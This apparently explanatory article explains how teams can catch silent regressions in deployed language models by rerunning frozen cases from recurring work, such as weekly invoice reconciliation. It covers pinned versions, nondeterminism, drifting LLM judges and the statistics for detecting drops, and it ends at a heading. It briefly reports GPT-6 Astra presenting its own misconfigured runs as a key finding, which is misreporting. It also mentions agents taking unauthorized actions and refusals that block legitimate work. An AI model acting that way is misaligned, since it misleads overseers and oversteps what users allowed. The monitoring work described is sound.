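# Recurring User Workflows as Early Warnings of Regressions in Deployed AI Models

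## Regressions in deployed models and the idea of a repeated task

A regression in a deployed AI model is a change that makes the system worse at something its users rely on. The term comes from software engineering, where it means that a feature worked before an update and fails after it. Customers can usually see updates to ordinary software coming, because each component has a version number and the company using it decides when to install the next one. Large language models, however, mostly run on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and a customer's program sends requests to an endpoint, meaning an address together with a model name. The provider can change what runs behind that name without changing the name, the price or the customer's code. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) treats this as a supply-chain problem, since companies are building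 on a component that its maker can change without a new version number.

Providers test their models before release, but they cannot test every job customers will use them for. Many of these jobs recur. Accountants close the books each month, and lawyers repeatedly check the same kind of lease. Customers who regularly give such a job to the same AI system can compare each result with earlier ones, and this comparison might give an early warning when the system gets worse.

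### What a user depends on

"The model" is a loose name for at least four things, and a change in any of them can alter the answers.

In ChatGPT, the same model name has sometimes referred to different sets of weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-4o on January 29, 2025 with training data that ran to June 2024 instead of November 2023, but kept the name. A later update made the model overly agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew that update on April 29.

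The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the weights and route requests to them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-5.2 became about 40% faster in February 2026 for customers whose programs call the model directly, with no change to its weights. Engineers intend such work to leave the model's answers unchanged, but faults do occur. A later entry describes a bug in image encoding, the step that converts a picture into a form the model can process. The bug had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI fixed it on September 25, 2026, three days after releasing the two models. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. It did not specify where the bug was, but it was probably in the serving stack. The bug was a concern for people who send scanned documents but not for those who send only plain text.

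The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, context and settings. In a chat product, the provider writes the harness. For example, on January 22, 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, to make the model's default personality more conversational. A company that builds its own AI agent writes much of the harness itself, so an edit by one of its own employees may be what made the results worse.

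The last layer is default settings, including how long a model reasons before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also mistakenly shortened the Extended setting, which is meant for problems where depth and accuracy matter more, and did not restore it until February 4. A default can also determine which model answers. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, some subscribers could find GPT-6.1 Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol in a default preset.

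### Pinned versions and names that move

A customer can guard against some of this by using a pinned version, which is a model name that the provider promises will keep pointing to the same model. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. The two can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives the examples of "claude-sonnet-4-5", an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, and "claude-sonnet-4-6", a pinned snapshot with no date in its name.

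OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to the model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI repointed it on August 6 and again on October 7, 2026, and each time recommended other models for production work. Google repoints its "latest" alias with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. Google says its stable models "usually don't change", which is a weaker commitment than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends running evaluations as well as using pinned versions, and the evaluations matter because pinning guarantees less than the name suggests.

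Anthropic commits to not updating the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. It can still change the request router, the safety classifiers that screen traffic and the logic that picks each word, and such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. Anthropic says that if a previously stable ID starts to behave unexpectedly, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Using a fixed model ID therefore removes one possible cause of a regression but leaves several others. Every model ID also has its own retirement date, so a customer who has built up a year of results on one model will eventually have to start again on another.

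People who use a chat window often can't pin a model version. When Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models through the web interface, they found no fixed version identifiers and had to rely on the visible model name and the time of day.

### Drift, regression and chance

Behavioral drift is any change over time in how a deployed system responds to the same input, for better or worse. A regression is drift that makes the responses worse for a particular user's task. For example, GPT-5.2 Instant's more conversational tone was drift for all users but a regression only for those whose work suffered from it. Responses can also differ when nobody has changed the system, which is random variation rather than drift.

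Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

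In practice, a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines showed this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at that setting. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

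The cause is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it returns 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, whereas doing the subtraction first returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny and usually do not matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant code so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The new code was slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model,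 it took 42 seconds to do work that had taken 26.

A user's answer can therefore change because other people sent more requests that minute. Whether the change matters depends on how one scores the answer. Queens is part of New York City, so a fact check would pass both versions, but an exact-wording check would report a difference.

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured the same effect by dividing the number of distinct answers to a prompt by the number of runs. For GPT-4o mini, this ratio was 0.24 at temperature 0 and 0.99 at temperature 0.7. The study covers only two small, older models and compares wording rather than meaning, so the exact figures will not apply to current systems. Some customers also cannot lower the temperature, because OpenAI does not let users of GPT-6 Astra set it. Papers use the word "drift" differently. Nicholson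 calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", while Chishti and colleagues reserve "behavioral drift" for unintended changes that can break an application.

The distinction is hard to apply to a single result. In tests by Chishti and colleagues, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They took this as a hint of a silent infrastructure change. That is possible, but chance explains the failure about as well, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

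### Recurring workflows and canary tasks

An accounting team might reconcile supplier invoices every Monday using an AI agent, a model that works through a job in several steps and uses tools. The agent reads the week's invoices, some of which are scans, matches each one to a purchase order and a payment, and lists those that do not agree. Products now support such routines. For example, OpenAI added recurring schedules to its service for building agents in October 2026.

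The Monday job is a recurring workflow, a professional task that a user repeats in similar form with new material each time. The kind of work stays constant, as does the standard for judging it if the team is careful, but the invoices change. If the agent makes twice as many mistakes one Monday, it may have become worse, or a new supplier may have sent forty pages in an unfamiliar layout. Even trivial differences in the input add variation. When Nicholson replaced a few words of each prompt with synonyms, the share of distinct answers from GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 rose from 0.24 to 0.57, and invoices from different weeks differ by much more than a few synonyms.

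The team therefore also keeps 40 past cases for which its accountants have already settled the correct outcome. It stores the documents unchanged, runs all 40 cases through the agent every Monday and marks them by the same rule. These are called canary tasks, which are frozen copies of a task rerun on a schedule with identical input and scoring to reveal change. A week of harder cases cannot lower their score, so any drop must come from one of the four layers or from chance.

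The drawback of that control is that the 40 cases can reveal problems only with the kinds of invoice they contain. If the agent handles the new supplier's layout badly, the canary score will stay level while the live work suffers, and the old cases will resemble the live work less as the business changes. The live work does not have this limitation, since it is by definition the work the team cares about. The team has reason to keep both, because neither can replace the other.

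A canary task differs from a canary release, in which engineers give new software to a small share of users first and watch for trouble before everyone else receives it. This requires control over the release. The accounting team doesn't have that control, but it can run its 40 cases without knowing that anything has changed.

### The claim and its conditions

The proposal predicts that when a deployed system gets worse at a job, people who repeat that job and score the results will get a justified alarm sooner than they would from complaints, release tests or general benchmarks. An alarm is justified if the system has become worse and the results are too poor to be well explained by chance. The methods can be compared by their detection delay, the time between the start of the regression and a justified alarm. The claim fails if the alarm comes no sooner than it would from the other methods,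 or if false alarms are so frequent that the team learns to ignore them.

There are decent reasons to expect recurring user workflows to give early warning of regressions. Providers run release tests when they ship something, but the accidental cut to Extended thinking was a side effect of a settings change, so there was no new model to test. General benchmarks average over tasks that somebody else chose, and an update can raise the average while breaking particular tasks that used to work. Researchers call this pattern negative flips, as Chishti and colleagues note in their review of earlier studies. Complaints depend on people noticing a decline and on someone taking them seriously. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, noticed a decline in their own work in spring 2026, but noticing a decline doesn't measure it.

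A weekly test can give early warning only of regressions that last. Had the accounting team relied on Extended thinking in January 2026, it would have run its cases on four Mondays before OpenAI restored the setting, giving it a fair chance to notice the problem. But its Monday tests would have missed the image-encoding bug, because OpenAI released the affected models on a Tuesday and fixed the bug that Friday.

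Four things must hold for the proposal to succeed:

1. The task stays comparable. This Monday's score has to mean the same as last month's. For the 40 frozen cases that is largely a matter of discipline: if the agent consults a live supplier database, for instance, the team must store a copy of that too. For the live invoices it is much harder.

2. The score is reliable. Two accountants who mark the same reconciliation should reach the same verdict, and a marking rule should not penalize the agent for writing "Queens" one week and "New York City" the next.

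3. The drop exceeds the noise. With 40 cases, each one is worth 2.5 percentage points. A fall from 38 correct to 36 might be a regression or might be two coin-flips that went the wrong way, and the team cannot know which until it has learned how much the score moves when nothing has changed.

4. The cause can be located. New weights, altered safety policies, a change in the serving system and plain randomness can all look the same from outside, as Chishti and colleagues point out. The pattern of failures can help. If only the scanned invoices go wrong, image handling is the obvious suspect. A dated record of the model name, instructions and settings helps too, because it lets the team rule out its own edits before it writes to the provider. This condition is arguably weaker than the others, since an alarm without a known cause is still a good reason to check the week's invoices by hand.

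## Turning recurring professional work into a repeatable measurement

To turn forty old invoice cases with known answers into a test, the accounting team still has to decide which cases to include, what each case's starting state should contain, how to send the work to the model, and who marks the results. A poor decision on any of these can cause a false alarm or hide a real decline.

### Choosing the cases

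Anson Ho's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) proposes picking tasks that people do regularly at work and retesting AI on them. Ho wanted to forecast automation rather than detect regressions in a model, but the criticism of ordinary benchmarks applies to both. Benchmark makers want tests they can run quickly, frequently and without human graders. This limits them to clean tasks with definite answers and leaves out the messier parts of a job, where a model may be weakest.

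The accounting team can avoid this by drawing its cases from the records of past weeks. It should sort them into groups by what could go wrong: scans, part payments, duplicate invoices that may be fraudulent, and plain matches. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each group, because otherwise a gain in one can cancel out a failure in another. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, follow the output format every time and never violate a security rule. They admit they set their own thresholds by intuition, and that nobody yet has a principled way to tell whether a set of cases covers enough.

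Some public tests come close to this kind of work. Zapier, which sells software for automating office tasks, bases its AutomationBench on patterns in its customers' automations, including finance and support, according to its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. GDPx's makers commissioned 206 tasks from 14 specialized data partners. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately left out government and real estate, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). The test would therefore offer little to a property manager. Even in finance, a public test can't contain the layouts that this team's suppliers use. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* also describes the tasks in professional benchmarks as well defined and relatively self-contained. Public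 tests are useful as a second opinion, but the team has to rely mainly on its own cases.

### Freezing the starting state

A frozen case should include everything the agent could see or reach on the original day. For the invoices, that means:

- the original files, with scans kept as images, since a stored text version would bypass the image handling that failed in September 2026;
- the purchase orders, payments and supplier records as they stood that week;
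- the instructions, tool descriptions, settings and version of the agent's own code;
- the date, because an agent that decides whether an invoice is overdue will otherwise get a different answer each Monday.

Tools are difficult to make repeatable. The simplest approach is to record what the supplier database returned the first time and replay it, but this fails if the agent makes a new query, as a changed agent may. A working copy of the database takes more work to set up but can answer any query. The team must also restore the copy after every run, or the agent may find last Monday's finished reconciliation and submit it.

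Using a copy also prevents the agent from doing damage. When Ho let OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas transfer an article to Epoch's real newsletter account, which had more than ten thousand subscribers, the cursor at one point hovered over the publish button. Atlas didn't click it, but tests run on real accounts could cause errors such as paying a supplier twice.

The team then has to choose whether to test through the provider's endpoint or through the chat product. A program can send the cases to the endpoint, which is cheap and easy to schedule and gives the team control over the settings. But if the accountants work in a chat product, an endpoint test leaves out the provider's system prompt, its default thinking time and its choice of model. Such a test would probably have missed the shortened thinking times in ChatGPT in January 2026. Testing through the product includes these layers, but it is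 slow. Chishti and colleagues had to generate their responses by hand. Saved memories and personal settings can also carry over from one run to the next, so the team needs a separate account with those features off.

The best default is to test through the route the live work uses, whether that is the product or the endpoint. Testing both, if resources allow, can also help explain a drop. If the product's score falls while the endpoint's stays level, the model's weights are less likely to be the cause.

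### Automatic checks and expert marking

Invoice matching suits automatic scoring because the correct outcome is a list of mismatched invoices. A short program can compare the agent's list with a stored correct list. If the agent also updates records, the program can check the final state of the database rather than the steps the agent took. Zapier scores its benchmark this way, with fixed criteria and no AI judge. The check stays the same every week and costs almost nothing to run.

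A program checks only what somebody thought to specify. To measure how much this can miss, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four project maintainers whether they would accept AI-written changes to their projects' code. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark graded by software tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, and the models scored on average about 24 percentage points higher with the automatic grader than with the maintainers. Common complaints concerned code quality, but some changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

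A grader that is always 24 points too generous would be tolerable in an alarm, because its score would still fall when the work got worse. The greater danger is a score that moves separately from the quality of the work. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, more changes passed the tests, but the share that maintainers accepted hardly moved. A score could also hold steady while the work got worse. For example, an agent might keep listing the right invoices while its explanations of the mismatches became useless to the person who has to call the supplier.

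Experts can judge those explanations, but their judgments are noisy too. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged, and its maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the disagreement may come from the setting, since the issues were old and the reviewers lacked their usual automated tools. The figure is still a reason not to treat one accountant's verdict as the truth. An individual's standards also drift. Tim Schipper judged eight entries to an AI safety contest and used a script to check for consistency. The script showed that the standard applied had dropped by three quarters of a level (Schipper, 2026, *Eight reports, one bar*). An accounting team can test for this drift by mixing a few already marked reports from earlier weeks into each Monday's pile without labeling them.

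A written rubric helps because it replaces one overall judgment with many smaller ones. For the invoices, it might include separate checks for whether the report names the right purchase order, states the size of the difference and suggests the correct next step.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI followed Ho's proposal with the most thorough published attempt to test models on an organization's own work by its own standards. For a round in October 2026, it prepared 11 tasks based on its staff's work, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. They had one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

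Epoch graded the output against the rubric items it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. It also reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. An accept-or-reject score would therefore have put even the leading models near zero, where a decline would not show, whereas the rubric put them in the middle of the scale.

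Expert readers also caught errors that a fixed check could easily miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second set of results, covering those two models and four others. Again, none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of general benchmarks. This is decent evidence for one part of the early-warning proposal, that an organization's own tasks can reveal weaknesses that general benchmarks miss. However, the results compare different models rather than following one system over time.

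Epoch's design would work poorly as a weekly check for regressions. With only one attempt at each of 11 tasks, chance can greatly affect the results, and Hong and colleagues say the evaluation takes more work than most standard benchmarks. Marking is a large part of that work. If an expert needed half an hour for each piece, marking 11 tasks from six models would take 33 hours. The accounting team has only one agent to check, but at five minutes a case, its 40 cases would still take an accountant over three hours every Monday.

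### Scoring with another model

The team could save those hours by having a second language model mark the reports against the rubric. In an evaluation described in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), one call to a strong judge model with about 600 tokens of input cost $0.00156. At that price, marking 40 reports would cost about six cents, though real reconciliations would be longer and cost more. The team should not use the same model to write and mark the reports, because a judge may favor the output of a related model.

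A judge model also runs behind an endpoint, so its provider can update it. Suppose the agent's reports are as good as last month's, but a new version of the judge is stricter about missing detail. The score falls, and the team complains to the agent's provider even though only the judge changed. A more lenient judge can hide a real decline, which is worse because nobody investigates.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effects of such updates by having older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals with the same rubric. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma seemed stricter, but the effect was small on the wider pool of proposals and may have been chance. The newer Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific explanation for each one,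 so a reader who sampled its comments would have noticed nothing wrong.

The repair depends on what changed:

| Change in the judge | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| All scores shift, order intact | The average moves but the ranking holds | Adjust the old scores to the new scale |
| The order changes | Some reports that ranked lower now rank higher | Have the new judge rescore the old reports |
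| Scores bunch together | Nearly everything gets the same mark | Do not use the new judge |

A comparison of averages would miss the difference between these cases. When Zhang and Yang ranked the proposals and took the top 30%, the update to Mistral changed 59% of that selection, and even the milder update to Qwen changed 37%. No adjustment of the old scores can recover an order that has changed, so the team should store every report the agent writes, not only its score. Zhang and Yang suggest auditing each new judge with about 200 calls on material from the user's own field. The field matters because the same version of Mistral could still distinguish good work from bad on code reviews.

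This audit requires the team to know when the judge has changed. For silent updates, Li proposes a set of anchors, fixed items that people have already scored. The current judge rescores them regularly, and a program tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. Nothing the agent does can affect the anchors, so a change in the gap means the judge has changed. The accounting team could keep 30 old reports as anchors and mix them in with the new ones each Monday.

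A common way to watch the gap is to test the most recent results again each time a new one arrives, with a 5% chance of error per test. Those chances accumulate, and in Li's simulations the method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the judge has changed. If the judge has not changed, each bet is fair, so the gambler's money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20. The team can therefore check the total as often as it likes and raise an alarm if it reaches 20 dollars. When Li swapped one Gemini model for another without signaling the change to the monitor, this method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. It did so in 110 of 120 runs when Li made the judge's instructions stricter. If the agent's score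 and the anchors both set off alarms close together, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge's scores are not reliable evidence that the agent has changed.

A judge can also become less accurate without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term judge drift for a fixed judge that agrees less with human markers because the cases it marks have changed. On live invoices, this could happen whenever a new type of supplier appears. The frozen cases reduce the risk but do not remove it, since an updated agent may write its reports in a style the judge has never marked. An accountant should therefore occasionally check a few of the newest reports and add them to the anchors.

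### Recording a baseline

Once the scoring rules are set, the team runs all the cases several times over a few weeks. These baseline runs give a pass rate for each case and show how much the total score varies when nothing seems to have changed.

Selecting cases by their results can inflate the baseline. Suppose the team tries 60 candidates once and keeps 40 that the agent got right. Some of those passes were lucky, so the score starts at 100% and drops the following Monday, although the agent is the same. The team can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the cases and fresh runs to set the baseline. It should also keep the baseline fixed. If it compares each Monday only with the previous month, it may never notice a decline of one point a month.

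After that, the user can run the same cases every Monday, and again whenever the provider announces a change, saving the model name, time, settings and full output each time.

### Which cases carry information

Suppose the agent passes a case with probability *p*. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the agent passes half the time, and zero when the agent always passes or always fails.

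Variance is noise, so it may seem odd to want cases that have more of it. The reason is that a small change in ability has the most effect on cases that could go either way. A standard model from educational testing makes this precise. It gives the agent an ability *θ* and the case a difficulty *b*, and sets

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

In this model, a small change in ability changes the pass rate by *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount. The information in one run is the square of that effect divided by the variance:

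[*p*(1 − *p*)]² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *p*).

So a case the agent passes half the time carries 0.25 units of information, and one it passes 99% of the time carries about 0.01. The team would need about 25 of the easy cases to learn as much about a small decline as it would from one uncertain case. If ability fell by half a unit, a 50% pass rate would drop to 38%, but a 99% pass rate would drop only to about 98%.

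Very hard cases have the same weakness, because when an agent already fails almost every task, its score can't fall much further. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, the best agents still scored below 5% when Epoch AI reviewed it.

The formula assumes that a regression slightly lowers one general ability, but many faults don't work that way. A severe bug in image encoding, for example, might make an agent misread scans it had always read correctly. Easy cases are very good at revealing such failures because their results are so steady. If 20 cases each fail once in a thousand runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail by chance on the same Monday about once in 5,000 weeks. A fault that made the agent fail half of them would be obvious the first time they were run.

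In practice, the team can't know the failure rate that well. Even if all 20 cases pass on each of eight Mondays, those 160 passes are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. At that rate, two failures on one Monday would happen about once in 17 weeks. When a case fails unexpectedly, the team should rerun it several times the same day to distinguish a chance failure, which will mostly disappear, from a lasting fault such as a broken image reader.

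This is also why a team should be slow to delete cases that have become easy. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task made sense for measuring progress, but a test meant to detect regressions should keep it, because a regression would disrupt work the organization has handed over to AI.

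### Signals from how the work was done

A pass or fail result gives little information about an agent's run that may have lasted an hour. The run's log also contains process signals, which describe how the agent did the work.

| Signal | What a shift may reveal | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | Less reasoning per case, or aimless repetition | A more concise model |
| Tool calls | Skipped or duplicated checks | A new tool that replaces several old ones |
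| Files read before an edit | Changes to records without the relevant context | A harness that now supplies the context directly |
| Retries | Malformed requests to tools | A brief outage in the company's own database |
| Refusals | A safety filter that blocks legitimate work | A request that the agent was right to refuse |
| Early stopping | Invoices left unprocessed | A token limit that the team set too low |
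| User corrections | More mistakes in live work | A new colleague who checks more carefully |
| Unauthorized actions | An agent that exceeds its permissions | Permissions that somebody has tightened |

Some of these signals can change before outcomes do. An agent that stops opening the purchase order before it marks an invoice as matched will still be right most of the time, because most invoices do match. The number of files it reads drops immediately, even though its pass rate may barely change. An audit of Claude Code logs in spring 2026 relied on this kind of evidence.

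None of these shifts is a regression by itself, because users rely on the result, not on how many files the agent read. An agent that uses half as many tokens may be careless or more efficient. Refusals are just as ambiguous. Chishti and colleagues gave Claude models a prompt with missing data, and several returned an empty record, citing security concerns, while the older Haiku 3.5 filled one in. A user who wanted complete records would call the change a regression, but an accountant might prefer it.

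Normal process signals don't prove that the work is good, either. The newer Mistral judge wrote specific comments in the correct format and at ordinary length, but its scores were useless because it gave nearly every proposal the same one. A shift in a process signal is best treated as a reason to run more cases and check the outcomes.

User corrections and unauthorized actions need separate treatment. Users correct the agent only in live work, not in frozen reruns, so the correction rate can change because of the invoices or the staff as well as the agent. If the agent attempts even one unauthorized action, such as approving a payment it has no right to approve, the team should investigate that day, whether or not the rate has gone up.

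### When the cases grow old

A frozen set of cases slowly becomes less useful as its facts go out of date. For example, if a tax rate changes, an agent that applies the current rate fails a case whose stored answer uses the old one. The team may then mistake an improvement for a regression. Supplying the old date and tax table with the case delays this problem, but eventually the case no longer resembles the company's work.

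Saturation is a slower change. As models improve, the uncertain cases become easy, and the set can no longer show small declines, though it can still show large ones. This happened quickly to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had already reached parity with industry experts on it.

Cases can also leak into a model's training data, either because someone posts them publicly or because the provider trains on what its customers send. A model trained on the answers can pass a case without doing the work, so leakage raises the score and may hide a decline. The main protections are keeping the cases private and checking the provider's data terms. The team can also write fresh cases that resemble the old ones and compare the scores. Epoch used a similar check when it tested models on Slay the Spire, a familiar video game that is nearly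 ten years old, and on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting and 17% at the original's, which suggests that prior knowledge of the original did not explain its skill. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Fresh cases may also differ in difficulty from the old ones, which would make their scores hard to compare.

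If a team replaces some of its test cases with harder ones, the resulting drop in the score can look like a regression. Running the old and new cases side by side largely prevents this confusion. Suppose the team wants to replace ten cases. For eight weeks, it runs the ten old cases and their ten replacements on the same Mondays, through the same agent and with the same scoring. If the agent passes 80% of the old cases and 70% of the new ones, the new cases are ten points harder for this agent, so the team lowers the baseline for that part of the set by ten points.

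The correction is an estimate for the agent that produced it. It may not hold for a later model, which might be better at the old cases and worse at the new ones. It is therefore safer to replace a few cases at a time and keep the rest for comparison. The team should also avoid replacing any cases while it is investigating a drop, because only the old cases allow a direct comparison with the period before the drop.

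A change to the marking rule needs the same treatment, even if the cases stay the same. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Terminal-Bench 4.1 contains the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but uses updated checking programs. Readers can tell from the new version number that they shouldn't join the two series of scores. If the accounting team has stored the agent's old reports, it can go further by marking them again under the new rule and recalculating the baseline from the beginning.

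## How large a drop must be before repeated tasks can show it

Suppose an agent passes 29 of 50 runs, or 58%. Even if nothing changes, it might pass 25 or 33 of the next 50 by chance. The accounting team needs to know how much the agent's score varies by chance before it can call a drop a regression.

### The error in a pass rate

If the agent passes each run with probability *p*, the result of one run has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent runs add up, so the number of passes in *n* runs has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* gives the pass rate, and it divides the variance by *n*². The square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

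SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For 50 runs at 58%, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50), or about 7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, each way, from 44% to 72%.

An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate sounds when the score is at least 1.96 standard errors from the baseline. If the true drop is exactly that large, random variation will keep the alarm from sounding half the time. For an 80% chance of an alarm, the true drop must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. This is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that a test will usually flag. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the same multiple for tests of safety-related behavior. With 50 runs and a baseline long enough that its own error is negligible, the minimum detectable effect is about 20 points.

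When the team compares two periods of equal length, both scores contain error. The number of runs needed in each period is then

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| Drop from 58% | Runs per period, different tasks each time | Runs per period, same tasks, 20% of results flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 160 |
| 5 points | 1,550 | 630 |
| 2 points | 9,600 | 3,900 |

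All these figures are for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. The figures in the right-hand column are lower because they are based on comparing each task with its own past results.

### Comparing each task with its own past

Because the team reruns the same 40 cases, it can subtract each case's old result from its new one, and the differences in difficulty between invoices cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance.

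Only cases whose results changed give evidence about a decline. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies this in a version of McNemar's test (1947), which compares the number of cases that got worse with the number that got better. If the system is unchanged, each changed result is equally likely to be better or worse, so the test calculates how often tossing a fair coin once per changed case would give a split at least this lopsided.

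If a score falls from 38 correct out of 40 to 36 because two cases got worse and none got better, the team has learned almost nothing. If each changed case were equally likely to get better or worse, both would get worse one time in four. A fall from 32 to 26 is stronger evidence. If seven cases got worse and one got better, the chance of a split at least that skewed toward worse is 3.5%. If ten got worse and four got better, the net fall is the same but the chance is 9%, because more changes mean more noise. Comparing only the totals would miss this difference and put the 15-point drop at only about 1.5 standard errors in both cases.

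With enough questions, the method can find very small losses. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon reran an unchanged Llama model on 25,282 benchmark questions. About 1.3% of the results flipped, but accuracy changed by only 0.02 points. They then stored a larger Llama model's working memory at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run. The test detected a loss of 0.3 points using 20,282 questions, far more than an accounting team will ever have.

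The number of flips alone does not measure regression. Two compressed versions of the smaller model each changed about 9% of the results, but one lost 0.8 points of accuracy and the other lost none.

Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks that are unlikely to flip, because running them takes resources but adds no signal. This conflicts with the case for keeping easy tasks, and their own check shows that removing tasks can lose signal. They cut almost half of a large benchmark because those questions had never flipped in ten runs of the original model. The trimmed set missed 14% of the flips that a heavily compressed model produced on the full benchmark, so compression had affected some of the questions that had looked steady.

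### Why 40 tasks run ten times are not 400 tasks

Repeating the 40 cases ten times gives 400 results. Whether they are worth 400 depends on what the team wants to know.

Repetition works well if the question is whether the agent got worse on these 40 cases. It makes each case's pass rate more precise and reduces the variance of the total to a tenth. Running each case 16 times before a change and 16 times after it would be enough to detect a 5-point drop on this set, according to the table's right-hand column.

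Repetition helps much less in measuring how well the agent handles invoices in general, because ten runs of one invoice give no information about a layout that isn't in the set. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times with each of two prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result, pass or fail, all five times, so the repeats mostly confirmed the first run.

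The usual correction divides the number of results by

1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*,

where *R* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between tasks. The median *ρ* in Zhou and colleagues' data was 0.74. If the invoice cases behaved similarly, 400 results would be worth about 52 separate invoices. Treating all the runs as independent made the error range about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct range for new problems by only 14% for the median model. These figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature, and a set with more uncertain cases would gain more from repetition.

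The same limit applies to a change in score. In a worked example with 198 questions and two models, Miller finds that sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6, because the models differ more on some questions than on others. Successive versions of one system probably differ less than two separate models do, so repetition should help more with them. But a fault that affects only scanned invoices will still cause a drop of a different size in each set of invoices.

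Test cases can also depend on one another, since ten from one supplier may all fail for the same reason. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Runs on the same day also share servers, and Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points from one server instance to another. The team should therefore spread its baseline over many Mondays, since a hundred runs on one afternoon could make the score look steadier than it is.

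### Testing with nothing changed

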